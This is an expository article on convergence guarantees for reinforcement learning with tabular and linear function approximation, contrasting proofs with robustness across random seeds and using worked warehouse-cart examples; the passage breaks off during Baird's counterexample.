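# Convergence guarantees for reinforcement learning with function approximation, and robustness to random seed as a substitute

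## Reinforcement learning, function approximation and random seeds

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Researchers have used it to train programs that play Atari games and Go, to fly small drones and to improve language models. For some reinforcement-learning methods, mathematicians have proved a convergence guarantee, a theorem about where the agent's estimates end up as training continues. Many methods in daily use have no such theorem, so their users instead train the same method several times, changing only the random numbers used in training, and check whether the results agree. Agreement between these runs is evidence of something rather different from what a convergence proof establishes.

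### States, actions, rewards and policies

A cart might move around a warehouse whose floor is a grid of 100 cells. At each time step the cart is in a state $s$, here the cell it occupies, and takes an action $a$, a move up, down, left or right. It then receives a reward $r$, a single number, and enters a new state $s'$. The reward is 1 when the cart enters a cell with a loading bay and 0 otherwise. Most of the theory assumes that the problem is a Markov decision process, which means that the state contains everything about the past that is relevant to what happens next.

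The agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of all future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets how much less:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, rewards of 1, 0 and 1 give a return of 1 + 0 + 0.81 = 1.81. Discounting also keeps the sum finite. A cart that earned 1 at every step forever would have a return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so no return in this warehouse can exceed 10.

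A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions in each state, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return of an agent that starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return of an agent that starts in $s$, takes action $a$ even if the policy would choose differently, and follows $\pi$ from then on. A cart that has a Q-function can choose its move by comparing four numbers and taking the move with the largest. In a problem with finitely many states and actions, some policy does at least as well as every other policy from every state. Its Q-function is written $Q^*$.

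### The Bellman equation and Q-learning

The value of a state depends on the values of the states that can follow it. The Bellman equation expresses this dependence:

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[\,r(s,a,s') + \gamma V^\pi(s')\,\big]$$

Here $p(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. In words, the value of a state is the reward the agent can expect on the next step plus the discounted value of wherever that step takes it, averaged over the policy's choices and over chance. For the best policy, a maximum replaces the average over the agent's later choices:

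$$Q^*(s,a) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[\,r(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\,\big]$$

Someone who knew all the probabilities could solve these equations by computation alone. An agent usually does not know them. It sees only transitions: it was in $s$, took $a$, received $r$ and landed in $s'$. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, keeps a table with one estimate $Q(s,a)$ per state and action, and uses each transition to adjust one entry:

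$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

The step size $\alpha$ sets how far the entry moves. Suppose the cart's current estimate for "move right from this cell" is 2. It moves right, enters a loading bay and receives a reward of 1, and the best entry for its new cell is 5. With a discount of 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. The old estimate is 3.5 below the target, so with a step size of 0.1, the new estimate is 2 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 2.35.

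The 5 in that calculation is an estimate, and early in training probably a bad one. Updating an estimate towards a target that contains another estimate is called bootstrapping. The cart could avoid bootstrapping by waiting until the end of its working day and adding up the discounted rewards it received. If they came to 3.2, that would be the target, and no other table entry would be used. Bootstrapping lets the agent learn after every step, and often faster, but the targets then shift whenever the estimates do. With a table, the entries still converge to $Q^*$ with probability 1, as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state and its step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.

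### Exploration, on-policy and off-policy learning

A cart that always took the move with the highest estimate might never learn that another move was better. The usual remedy is epsilon-greedy exploration, in which the cart picks a move at random with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise takes the move with the highest estimate. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and four moves, the cart takes the highest-rated move 92.5% of the time and each of the others 2.5% of the time, because the random pick can also land on the highest-rated move.

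Exploration makes the policy that gathers the data differ from the policy the agent wants to learn about. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) draws the standard distinction between on-policy methods, which evaluate and improve the same policy that generates the data, and off-policy methods, which learn about a target policy from data that a different policy generated.

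Suppose the cart explores in its new cell and picks a move with an estimated value of 1 instead of the best one, worth 5. An on-policy learner uses the move the cart actually made, so its target is 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, and the estimate falls from 2 to 1.99. Q-learning uses the best move regardless, so its estimate rises to 2.35 as before. Both results are sensible, because the on-policy learner is estimating the value of "move right" for a cart that will keep exploring, while Q-learning is estimating it for a cart that always makes the best move afterwards. Learning from a record of another cart's journeys would also be off-policy.

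### When the table no longer fits

The Q-table for the cart has 400 entries, 100 cells times four moves. Suppose parcels can lie anywhere on the floor, and the reward is 1 for each parcel the cart picks up. The state must then record the cart's position and which of the 100 cells hold a parcel, which makes $100 \times 2^{100}$ states, more than $10^{32}$. No computer could store the table. A worse problem is that the cart would almost never meet the same state twice, so nearly every entry would keep its starting value. The agent therefore has to apply what it learns in one state to similar states.

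Function approximation does this by replacing the table with a formula that has far fewer adjustable parameters than there are states. The simplest version uses linear features: fixed numbers $x_1(s,a), x_2(s,a), \dots$ that describe a state and an action, combined in a weighted sum

$$Q(s,a;w) = w_1 x_1(s,a) + w_2 x_2(s,a) + \dots$$

whose weights $w$ the agent learns. Someone still has to choose the features, and *Reinforcement Learning with Features*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, calls this "often a difficult engineering problem". The Q-learning update keeps its shape, except that the error now adjusts each weight in proportion to its feature:

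$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';w) - Q(s,a;w)\,\big]\,x(s,a)$$

A table is the special case with one feature for each state-action pair, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for every other pair. With fewer features than pairs, the estimates share weights.

Give the cart two features, a constant 1 and the number of parcels that lie ahead in the direction of the move, and let the weights start at 1 and 0.5. A move with two parcels ahead then has an estimated value of 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. Suppose the cart makes that move and picks up a parcel, and that the best move from its new cell has eight parcels ahead, for a value of 5. The estimate, reward and target are exactly those of the table example, and the discount and step size are the same too. The result of the update is quite different:

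| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 and 0.5 | 1.35 and 1.2 |
| Estimate for the move just made | 2 | 3.75 |
| Best estimate in the new cell | 5 | 10.95 |
| Target | 5.5 | 10.86 |
| Distance from estimate to target | 3.5 | 7.11 |

The update raised the intended estimate, but it also raised every other estimate that uses the same weights. The estimate inside the target rose by more, because that move has four times as many parcels ahead, so the intended estimate is now further from its target than before. The new cell has an estimated value of 10.95, although nothing in the warehouse can be worth more than 10. In ordinary training, the cart then acts from the new cell, and the next update lowers the weights because the estimate there is too high. Whether such corrections happen often enough depends on how often each state appears in the data, which is why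 the choice between on-policy and off-policy data matters for convergence.

A neural network is a formula with many more parameters, usually written $\theta$, that also learns its own features from raw inputs such as the pixels of a screen. Its update replaces the feature vector with the gradient $\nabla_\theta Q(s,a;\theta)$, the list of rates at which the estimate changes as each parameter changes:

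$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\bar\theta) - Q(s,a;\theta)\,\big]\,\nabla_\theta Q(s,a;\theta)$$

The bar over $\theta$ in the target means that the update treats the target as a fixed number, even though it also comes from a network. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) explains that value should flow backwards in time, from later rewards to earlier states, and that without the bar the update would also change the later estimate to fit the earlier one. The best-known algorithm that uses this update is the deep Q-network, or DQN, which adds a store of past transitions and a slowly updated copy of the network for computing targets. With a network, one step changes the estimates for almost every state, and nobody can tell from the parameters which estimates will change or by how much.

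### Runs and random seeds

Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training starts, such as the step size, the discount factor, $\varepsilon$ and the size of the network. A run is one complete training of one algorithm on one task. Training the cart from scratch for a million steps is one run, and training it from scratch again with the same settings is another.

The two runs will generally differ because training uses random numbers throughout, for instance to set the network's starting parameters and to choose exploratory moves. A computer produces these numbers with a pseudo-random generator, which turns a starting number, the random seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The generator is deterministic, so the same seed gives the same sequence.

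In *GzDRL*, Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026) trained a simulated drone to hover using PPO, a widely used deep reinforcement-learning algorithm. They built their simulator so that only the seed could vary. Five runs with the same seed all ended with a return of 18.43, and their networks had identical parameters at every checkpoint. Five runs with the seeds 1, 5, 25, 42 and 125 averaged 18.08 with a standard deviation of 1.27, and no two of the networks matched. The five identical runs provide no more information about PPO than a single run would. When researchers call a method robust to the seed, they mean that runs with different seeds give similar results, as the runs with five different seeds roughly did here.

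Training runs that differ only in their random seed do not always have the same outcome. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained PPO 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks, changing only the seed between runs. On one task, swinging up a pendulum, about 30% of the runs failed.

### A theorem for the table, seeds for the network

Tabular Q-learning has a convergence theorem, but the theorem does not cover DQN, which replaces the table with a neural network. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the assumption that it does among the common pitfalls of the subject. DQN as practitioners run it has no general convergence guarantee, though theorems exist for some versions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2023 result under which the estimates converge to the true Q-function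 if, among other conditions, the network can represent that function exactly. Nobody can check this condition for an Atari game, because nobody knows the game's true Q-function.

Papers on deep reinforcement learning therefore mostly argue from experiments, with learning curves averaged over a few seeds. *DAGent* (2026), on training language models to carry out research tasks, is a fairly typical case. It reports three seeds for each trained variant and describes its gains as "robust across training seeds" because the standard deviations stayed below 1.6 percentage points and no single seed reversed the ranking of the two training methods it compares. Three seeds may be enough to establish a large difference, but they are far too few for a small one. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) calculates that defending a gain of 2 percentage points takes roughly a hundred seeds for each method when the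 standard deviation between seeds is about 5 points.

More seeds would still leave a gap, because a convergence theorem describes what happens within a run as training continues, whereas seeds compare one run with another. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) trained tabular and DQN agents on the same 50 seeds. Near the end of training, the score of a typical DQN run still varied between checkpoints, with a standard deviation of 5 to 21 points depending on the variant and the task, compared with at most 0.6 for the paper's own tabular method. Averaging over seeds smooths this variation out of the published curve. So even if ten DQN runs with different seeds finish at nearly the same average score, that may be weak evidence of how an eleventh run would perform, or how the same ten would perform after twice as much training.

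## What a convergence guarantee promises

A convergence guarantee has four parts: an exact algorithm; assumptions about the problem, the data and the step sizes; the limit that the estimates approach; and the sense in which they approach it, given that the data are random. Changing any of these parts produces a different statement, which may be false. The theorem for Q-learning with a table is a good example because its conclusion is very strong.

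### The theorem for tabular Q-learning

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, gave the first full proof. The algorithm is the one-entry table update with a step size $\alpha_t$ at time $t$. The problem must be a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1. The limit is $Q^*$, and the convergence is almost sure, meaning that it happens with probability 1. The remaining assumption concerns the step sizes. If the agent tries action $a$ in state $s$ at times $t_1, t_2, \dots$, then for every such pair

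$$\sum_i \alpha_{t_i} = \infty \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_i \alpha_{t_i}^2 < \infty.$$

Regehr and Ayoub (2021) point out in *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* that the agent must try every action in every state infinitely often, because an infinite sum needs infinitely many terms. Watkins and Dayan concede that this condition may look strong, but argue that no method could be sure of finding the best policy under a weaker one.

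The step sizes must add up to infinity so that an entry can lose the influence of its starting value. If the step size at the $n$th visit is $1/(n+1)^2$, for example, the entry keeps half of its starting value forever, because the product (1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)… equals 1/2. The squares of the step sizes must have a finite sum so that the noise averages out. With a constant step size of 0.1, the newest target always makes up a tenth of the estimate. If the targets vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, the estimate keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 0.23, however long training lasts. A step size of $1/n$ satisfies both conditions and makes the entry the plain average of its targets so far.

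Trying every move infinitely often is not enough to guarantee convergence. Suppose the whole table shares one step-size schedule, $1/t$ at time $t$, and the cart tries some move only at times 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The step sizes for that entry add up to 1, and it keeps about 29% of its starting value. Many early proofs avoid this problem by counting visits to each state-action pair separately, which practitioners rarely do. In *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, Zhang (2025) proved convergence for a shared schedule of $1/(t+2)^\nu$ with $\nu$ between 2/3 and 1. The data must come from a fixed policy that can get from any state-action pair to any other and does not cycle through them with a fixed period. Zhang checked the whole proof by computer in the proof language Lean, partly because published convergence proofs contain errors. For example, a major result in a peer-reviewed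 2012 paper on an off-policy method was entirely wrong.

### Why the Bellman update contracts

The proofs rest on a property of the Bellman equation. Write $\mathcal{B}Q$ for the table that results from applying the right-hand side of the equation for $Q^*$ to every entry of a table $Q$:

$$(\mathcal{B}Q)(s,a) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[\,r(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,\big]$$

This map is the Bellman optimality operator, and $Q^*$ is the table that it leaves unchanged. Take any two tables $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, and let $\lVert Q_1 - Q_2 \rVert_\infty$ be the largest difference between corresponding entries. The rewards cancel, which leaves

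$$\begin{aligned}
\big|(\mathcal{B}Q_1)(s,a) - (\mathcal{B}Q_2)(s,a)\big| &\le \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\Big|\max_{a'} Q_1(s',a') - \max_{a'} Q_2(s',a')\Big| \\
&\le \gamma\, \lVert Q_1 - Q_2 \rVert_\infty .
\end{aligned}$$

The last step holds because the maxima of two lists cannot differ by more than the largest difference between their corresponding entries, and because the probabilities add up to 1. So the operator is a contraction, meaning that applying it to any two tables shrinks the distance between them to at most $\gamma$ times what it was. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, the operator has exactly one fixed point, and applying it repeatedly converges to that point from any starting table.

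Repeated application is called value iteration. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) bounds its error after $k$ rounds by $\gamma^k/(1-\gamma)$, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the starting values are in the possible range. For the warehouse cart, with a discount of 0.9, this bound is $10 \times 0.9^k$, which falls below 0.1 after 44 rounds.

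### From exact updates to noisy ones

Value iteration needs the transition probabilities, which the cart does not have. Suppose the floor is slippery, so that "move right" leads to a cell worth 5 with probability 0.8 and to a cell worth 0 with probability 0.2, with no reward either way. The exact Bellman target is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. Q-learning uses the value of the cell the cart lands in, so its target is 4.5 or 0. This differs from the exact target by +0.9 or −3.6, and with those probabilities the average error is zero. Each Q-learning update is therefore a small step towards the exact Bellman update, plus noise that averages to zero.

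Stochastic approximation is the theory of such procedures. Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh (1993), in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, and Tsitsiklis (1994), in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*, used it to prove the Q-learning theorem. They had to extend the theory first. The classical results mostly relied on a smooth distance function, such as Euclidean distance, but the Bellman operator contracts the largest difference between entries.

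Tsitsiklis first shows that the table stays bounded, so suppose that from some time on every entry is within 10 of its correct value. With a discount of 0.9, the targets are on average within 9. The step sizes add up to infinity, so every entry eventually moves to within 9 as well, apart from the accumulated noise. The squares of the step sizes have a finite sum, so this noise eventually becomes smaller than any margin chosen in advance, and from some later time every entry is within, say, 9.1. Repeating the argument gives 8.3, and so on towards zero.

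Another route is the ordinary differential equation (ODE) method, which Chen and Maguluri (2026) outline in their survey *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms*. When the steps are small, the agent makes many updates while its estimates $x$ hardly change, so the noise largely cancels and the estimates follow the smooth path

$$\dot{x}(t) = \bar{F}(x(t)) - x(t),$$

where $\bar{F}(x)$ is the average target. If every solution of this equation ends up at the same stable point, then under mild conditions the noisy estimates converge to it almost surely. The method does not need a contraction, which makes it useful when features replace the table.

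### Three senses of convergence

Almost sure convergence means that each individual run converges with probability one. Convergence in mean square means that the squared error, averaged over runs, goes to zero. Neither implies the other. Suppose that at step $t$ the error is 1 with probability $1/t$ and 0 otherwise, independently of earlier steps. The expected squared error is $1/t$, which goes to zero, so a user who stops a run late will probably find no error. But almost every run returns to an error of 1 infinitely often, so almost no run converges.

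A finite-time result bounds the error after a given number of steps, on average or with a stated probability. It is the only one of the three that applies directly to an actual run.

### Weaker conclusions

Theorems for other methods often guarantee convergence only to a weaker limit than $Q^*$. The best of these limits is a fixed point with bounded error. Suppose the cart's features are identical in two cells whose true values are 4 and 6, so it must give both the same estimate. If it visits them equally often and learns from complete returns, the estimate settles at 5, and more training will not remove the error of 1 in each cell. With bootstrapping, the estimate may settle at a different value, and a good theorem bounds how much larger the error can be.

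Methods that adjust the policy directly usually have a weaker guarantee, convergence to a stationary point, which means that the parameters approach a setting where the gradient of expected return is zero. This guarantee does not limit how far the result falls short of the best policy. For example, if the expected return has peaks at 6 and 9, a run that starts on the slope of the lower peak can finish at 6.

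Convergence to a bounded set is an even weaker guarantee. A weight that alternates between 1 and 2 forever would satisfy it. *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2025) proves this kind of convergence for linear Q-learning with a particular kind of exploration.

Some combinations of method and data cannot have a convergence guarantee. In the earlier parcel example, one update of linear Q-learning widened the gap between estimate and target from 3.5 to 7.11. If the cart trained on that one transition repeatedly, the gap would grow by a factor of 2.03 with each update and exceed 4,000 after ten. This rules out any theorem that linear Q-learning converges on arbitrary data.

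### Bounded, settled and good

Four claims about training are easily confused: that the parameters stay bounded, that they settle, that the policy settles, and that the policy is good. The alternating weight stays bounded but never settles. A policy can settle even if the parameters do not. For example, if the estimates for the cart's four moves are 5, 3, 2 and 1, and each keeps fluctuating by up to 0.5, the first move always has the highest estimate, so the policy doesn't change. The policy could even settle while the weights diverge, because multiplying every estimate by ten doesn't change which move has the highest estimate.

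The estimates can also converge while the cart's choice of move does not. If two moves are equally good, their estimates converge to the same number, and the tiny errors that remain can keep changing which estimate is higher, so the cart switches between the moves forever. With a table this is harmless, since both moves are optimal.

Belomestny and colleagues give a bound that leads from good estimates to a good policy. If every entry is within $\varepsilon$ of $Q^*$, a policy that always takes the highest-rated move loses at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ from any state. For the cart, errors of 0.1 could therefore cost as much as 2, when no return can exceed 10. But if the best move in every cell beats every non-optimal one by more than $2\varepsilon$, the loss is zero. In a finite problem, the errors of tabular Q-learning eventually become that small, so from then on the highest-rated move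 is always an optimal one. (The cart's actual behaviour remains worse than this for as long as it makes exploratory moves.)

The argument fails when the limit is not $Q^*$. The cart's estimates have converged, but they are 5 for both the cell worth 6 and the cell worth 4, so its policy may settle on driving to the cell worth 4.

### What an asymptotic theorem leaves open

The Q-learning theorem guarantees convergence only in the limit, so bad results over any finite stretch of training are compatible with it. Tsitsiklis left the speed of convergence as a question for further research. That speed can depend heavily on choices that all satisfy the theorem's conditions.

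Suppose there is no noise, every entry starts too high by the same amount, and the cart updates all 400 entries at once in each round. With a discount of 0.9, the targets are too high by 90% of that amount, so a step of size $\alpha$ removes a fraction $0.1\alpha$ of the error. The table compares two step-size schedules that both satisfy the theorem's conditions.

| Step size in round $n$ | Rounds to halve the error | Rounds to quarter it | Rounds to cut it to an eighth |
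|---|---|---|---|
| $1/n$ | about 530 | about 540,000 | about 550 million |
| $1/n^{0.7}$ | about 34 | about 210 | about 660 |

With a step size of $1/n$, each further halving takes about a thousand times as many rounds. A researcher watching the learning curve would probably conclude that training had finished. Chen and Maguluri prove more generally that step sizes of the form $c/n$ give the fastest convergence rate if the constant $c$ is above a problem-dependent threshold, but that convergence can be arbitrarily slow if $c$ is below it. Step sizes that shrink more slowly than $1/n$ average out noise less efficiently, but their convergence rate does not depend on choosing $c$ correctly.

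Chen and Maguluri also give a finite-time bound for Q-learning with a small constant step size, which is closer to common practice. The initial error shrinks geometrically until the bound reaches a floor proportional to the step size. To bring the expected largest error to $\varepsilon$, the bound requires on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}(1-\gamma)^{-5}D^{-3}$ updates, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $D$ is the share of the data that comes from the rarest state-action pair. If the cart's 400 pairs are equally common and $\varepsilon$ is 1, this is about 6 trillion updates, before any constant factor.

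That number is a bound, not a forecast, and it is large partly because the proof covers many algorithms besides Q-learning. Belomestny and colleagues describe methods that estimate the transition probabilities first and then plan. By the same rough estimate, these methods need about 400,000 samples to find a policy whose value is within 1 of the best, given a simulator that can sample any state-action pair on request. Still, a bound in the trillions gives little reassurance to a practitioner who has trained for a million steps.

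### A guarantee for a different algorithm

A convergence theorem applies only to the algorithm it describes, and even a small change to the algorithm can mean the theorem no longer applies. Tsitsiklis noticed that the 1992 proof implicitly treats the step sizes for each state-action pair as fixed in advance, which excludes exploration that depends on what the agent has learned. Epsilon-greedy exploration does depend on what the agent has learned, so the 1992 proof did not strictly cover the most common way of running Q-learning. Tsitsiklis's own proof allows such exploration, so the conclusion still holds.

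A convergence guarantee may no longer hold if the rule for setting the step size changes. Differential temporal-difference learning estimates values when the goal is the average reward per step instead of a discounted sum. It converges if the step size for each state depends on how often the agent has visited that state. Antrobius and Zhang (2026), in *On the Divergence of Differential Temporal Difference Learning without Local Clocks*, constructed an example in which it can diverge if the step size depends only on the time. They know of no discounted method for which this choice affects convergence, so experience with discounted problems would have given no reason to expect the divergence. According to Blaser, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Almost Sure Convergence of Differential Temporal Difference Learning*, practitioners do not use the per-state counts, and neither did the researchers who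 introduced the algorithm, so this guarantee does not cover the version in use.

Sometimes a convergence proof relies mainly on the modification to the algorithm. Liu and colleagues list earlier analyses of linear Q-learning that add a target network, a store of past transitions, a penalty on large weights or a projection. A projection moves the weights back into a fixed region whenever an update takes them outside. This keeps the weights bounded, but it is no evidence that they would stay bounded in ordinary linear Q-learning.

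## Estimating the value of a fixed policy with linear features

Linear Q-learning has two difficulties: the estimates share weights, and the policy changes whenever the estimates do. Policy evaluation has only the first, because the agent estimates the value function $V^\pi$ of a fixed policy $\pi$. A convergence theorem exists for this problem with linear features, and the cases it leaves out are simple enough to work through by hand.

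The standard method is temporal-difference (TD) learning. Each state has a feature vector $x(s)$ and an estimated value $w^\top x(s)$. After a transition from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, the agent computes the TD error $\delta$, the distance from the estimate to its target, and adjusts the weights:

$$\delta = r + \gamma\, w^\top x(s') - w^\top x(s), \qquad w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\delta\, x(s).$$

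This is the linear Q-learning update without the maximum over actions. Dropping the maximum makes the update linear in $w$, which is why so much more is known about it.

### The expected update

When the steps are small, the average update determines where the weights go. Let $d(s)$ be the share of updates that the agent makes in state $s$, and let $D$ be the diagonal matrix of these shares. Let $P$ contain the probabilities $P(s,s')$ that the policy takes the agent from $s$ to $s'$, let $\bar r$ list the expected rewards, and let $\Phi$ have the feature vectors as its rows. Averaging over next states replaces $x(s')$ with $\sum_{s'}P(s,s')\,x(s')$. Averaging over states then gives an expected update of $\alpha(b - Aw)$, where

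$$A = \sum_s d(s)\,x(s)\Big(x(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s,s')\,x(s')\Big)^{\!\top} = \Phi^\top D\,(I - \gamma P)\,\Phi, \qquad b = \Phi^\top D\,\bar r .$$

With one weight, $A$ is a number. If $A = 0.5$ and the step size is 0.1, the average update multiplies the distance from the solution by 0.95. If $A = -0.5$, the factor is 1.05 and the weight diverges. A smaller step size slows the divergence but does not prevent it. With several weights, the expected update is stable if every eigenvalue of $A$ has a positive real part. This holds whenever $A$ is positive definite, meaning that $z^\top A z > 0$ for every nonzero vector $z$.

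The policy being evaluated determines $P$, and how the agent gathers data determines $D$. Whether TD converges depends largely on how well $D$ matches $P$.

### The projected Bellman equation

If the weights settle, they settle where $Aw = b$. Write $T$ for the policy's Bellman operator, $Tv = \bar r + \gamma P v$. Then $Aw = b$ is the same condition as

$$\Phi w = \Pi\, T\, \Phi w ,$$

where $\Pi$ replaces a value function with the closest one that the features can represent, weighting the squared difference in each state by $d(s)$. This is the projected Bellman equation. The Bellman update usually produces values that no choice of weights can represent, and the projection finds the nearest ones that some choice can. The solution, called the TD fixed point, is therefore a value function that the two steps together leave unchanged. With a table the projection does nothing, so the solution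 is $V^\pi$ itself.

### Why on-policy data give convergence

Sutton, Mahmood and White (2015), in *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning*, give a short proof that $A$ is positive definite when the data come from the policy's own long-run distribution. It concerns the middle part of $A$, the matrix $D(I-\gamma P)$, whose off-diagonal entries are all zero or negative. A matrix of this kind is positive definite if all its rows and columns have positive sums. The row for state $s$ sums to $(1-\gamma)\,d(s)$, which is always positive. The column for $s$ sums to

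$$d(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} d(s')\,P(s',s).$$

The first term is the share of updates that correct the estimate for $s$, and the second is the discounted share of updates whose targets use that estimate. An agent that follows the policy for a long time enters each state as often as it leaves it, so with on-policy data the two shares are equal before discounting. The sum in the second term therefore equals $d(s)$, and the column total is $(1-\gamma)\,d(s)$. This makes $A$ positive definite too, as long as no feature is a weighted sum of the others.

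Showing that the average update is stable is most of a convergence proof, but the proof must also account for the noise in individual updates. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997) did this in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, proving that linear TD converges with probability 1 to the solution of the projected Bellman equation. With finitely many states, the following assumptions are enough. The agent learns from one unbroken trajectory under the fixed policy, and the policy can get from every state to every other. The features are linearly independent. The step sizes never increase, don't depend on the data, and satisfy the same two conditions on their sums as in the Q-learning theorem.

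This theorem guarantees convergence from any starting weights, so Rawat is too sweeping in listing an "absence of global convergence guarantees outside of tabular settings" as a weakness of reinforcement learning, at least for policy evaluation. The theorem does not cover a policy that changes during learning.

### How far the limit can be from the true values

The Q-learning proof measured distance by the largest difference between entries. That does not work here, because a projection can increase the largest difference. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy used the distance

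$$\lVert v \rVert_D = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_s d(s)\,v(s)^2}$$

instead. Under on-policy data, $\lVert Pv\rVert_D \le \lVert v\rVert_D$: the square of an average is at most the average of the squares, and the next state has the same long-run distribution as the current one. So $T$ shrinks distances by a factor of $\gamma$. The projection never increases them, so $\Pi T$ shrinks them by at least as much.

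This also limits the error at the fixed point $\hat V = \Phi w$. Since $\hat V = \Pi T \hat V$ and $V^\pi = TV^\pi$,

$$\lVert \hat V - V^\pi\rVert_D \le \lVert \Pi V^\pi - V^\pi\rVert_D + \lVert \Pi T\hat V - \Pi TV^\pi\rVert_D \le \lVert \Pi V^\pi - V^\pi\rVert_D + \gamma\,\lVert \hat V - V^\pi\rVert_D ,$$

and rearranging gives

$$\lVert \hat V - V^\pi\rVert_D \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\lVert \Pi V^\pi - V^\pi\rVert_D .$$

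The norm on the right is the smallest error any weights can achieve. If the features can represent $V^\pi$ exactly, this error is zero and TD converges to $V^\pi$. Otherwise, at $\gamma = 0.99$, the error at the limit can be up to 100 times that minimum.

A footnote in the 1997 paper credits V. Papavassiliou with a better bound. The two errors on the right-hand side of the first inequality are orthogonal, so Pythagoras' theorem applies and the factor becomes $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$, which is about 7.1 at $\gamma = 0.99$. With the same $\gamma$ and rewards between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 100. If the best weights have an error of 2, the original bound allows an error of 200, which is uninformative, while the better bound allows about 14.

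Both bounds weight each state by how often the policy visits it. The estimate for a rarely visited state can be much further off.

### A two-state example of divergence

One corner of the warehouse has two cells and no loading bays. The policy moves the cart from cell 1 to cell 2 and keeps it there. Every reward is 0, so both true values are 0. A single feature equals 1 in cell 1 and 2 in cell 2, so the value estimates are $w$ and $2w$. Both are exact when $w = 0$. The discount factor is 0.99.

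In cell 1 the target is 0.99 × 2w = 1.98w and the estimate is $w$, so the update adds $0.98\alpha w$ to the weight. In cell 2 the target is again $1.98w$ but the estimate is $2w$. The TD error is $-0.02w$, and multiplying by the feature gives a change of $-0.04\alpha w$. If a share $p$ of the updates falls on cell 1, then

$$A = -0.98\,p + 0.04\,(1-p) = 0.04 - 1.02\,p .$$

This is negative once $p$ exceeds about 0.039. One update in cell 1 outweighs 24 updates in cell 2.

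A cart that follows the policy visits cell 1 at most once, so in the long run $p$ is 0 and the weight converges to 0. Suppose instead that the cart moves left or right at random and learns about the policy only from its moves to the right. Half of those moves start in cell 1, so $A = -0.47$. With a step size of 0.1, the expected weight grows by 4.7% per update, or about a hundredfold in 100 updates. Sutton, Mahmood and White use the same two states with a discount factor of 0.9, which gives $A = -0.2$.

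The mismatch can arise even if the cart never deviates from the policy. Suppose an engineer puts it back in cell 1 every 20 steps and leaves the reset out of the data. Then $p$ is 0.05, and with a step size of 0.1 the weight doubles about every 40 resets. With a reset every 30 steps, $p$ is 0.033 and the weight converges. An observer could not tell the two cases apart from the cart's behaviour between resets.

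The column sums show what went wrong. When $p$ is one half, every target uses the estimate for cell 2, but only half of the updates correct it, so the column sum is 0.5 − 0.99 = −0.49. (A negative column sum is a warning rather than proof of divergence. Here it turns negative at $p = 0.01$, well before $A$ does.)

Sampling all states equally often does not always prevent divergence, and neither does any other distribution chosen without regard to how the states follow one another. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved that for any such distribution over two or more states, there is a problem and a set of features for which the expected weight diverges if the discount factor is close enough to 1.

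### Baird's counterexample and the deadly triad

Leemon Baird's 1995 counterexample shows that the weights can diverge even without a restriction like the one above, where the single feature forces the value of cell 2 to be twice that of cell 1. In its seven-state version, six outer states all lead to a central state, which leads back to itself, and every reward is 0. The value of outer state $i$ is $2w_i + w_8$, and the value of the central state is $w_7 + 2w_8$. With eight weights for seven states, the features can represent every possible value function. The agent updates all seven states equally often, although an agent that followed the policy would stay in the central state.

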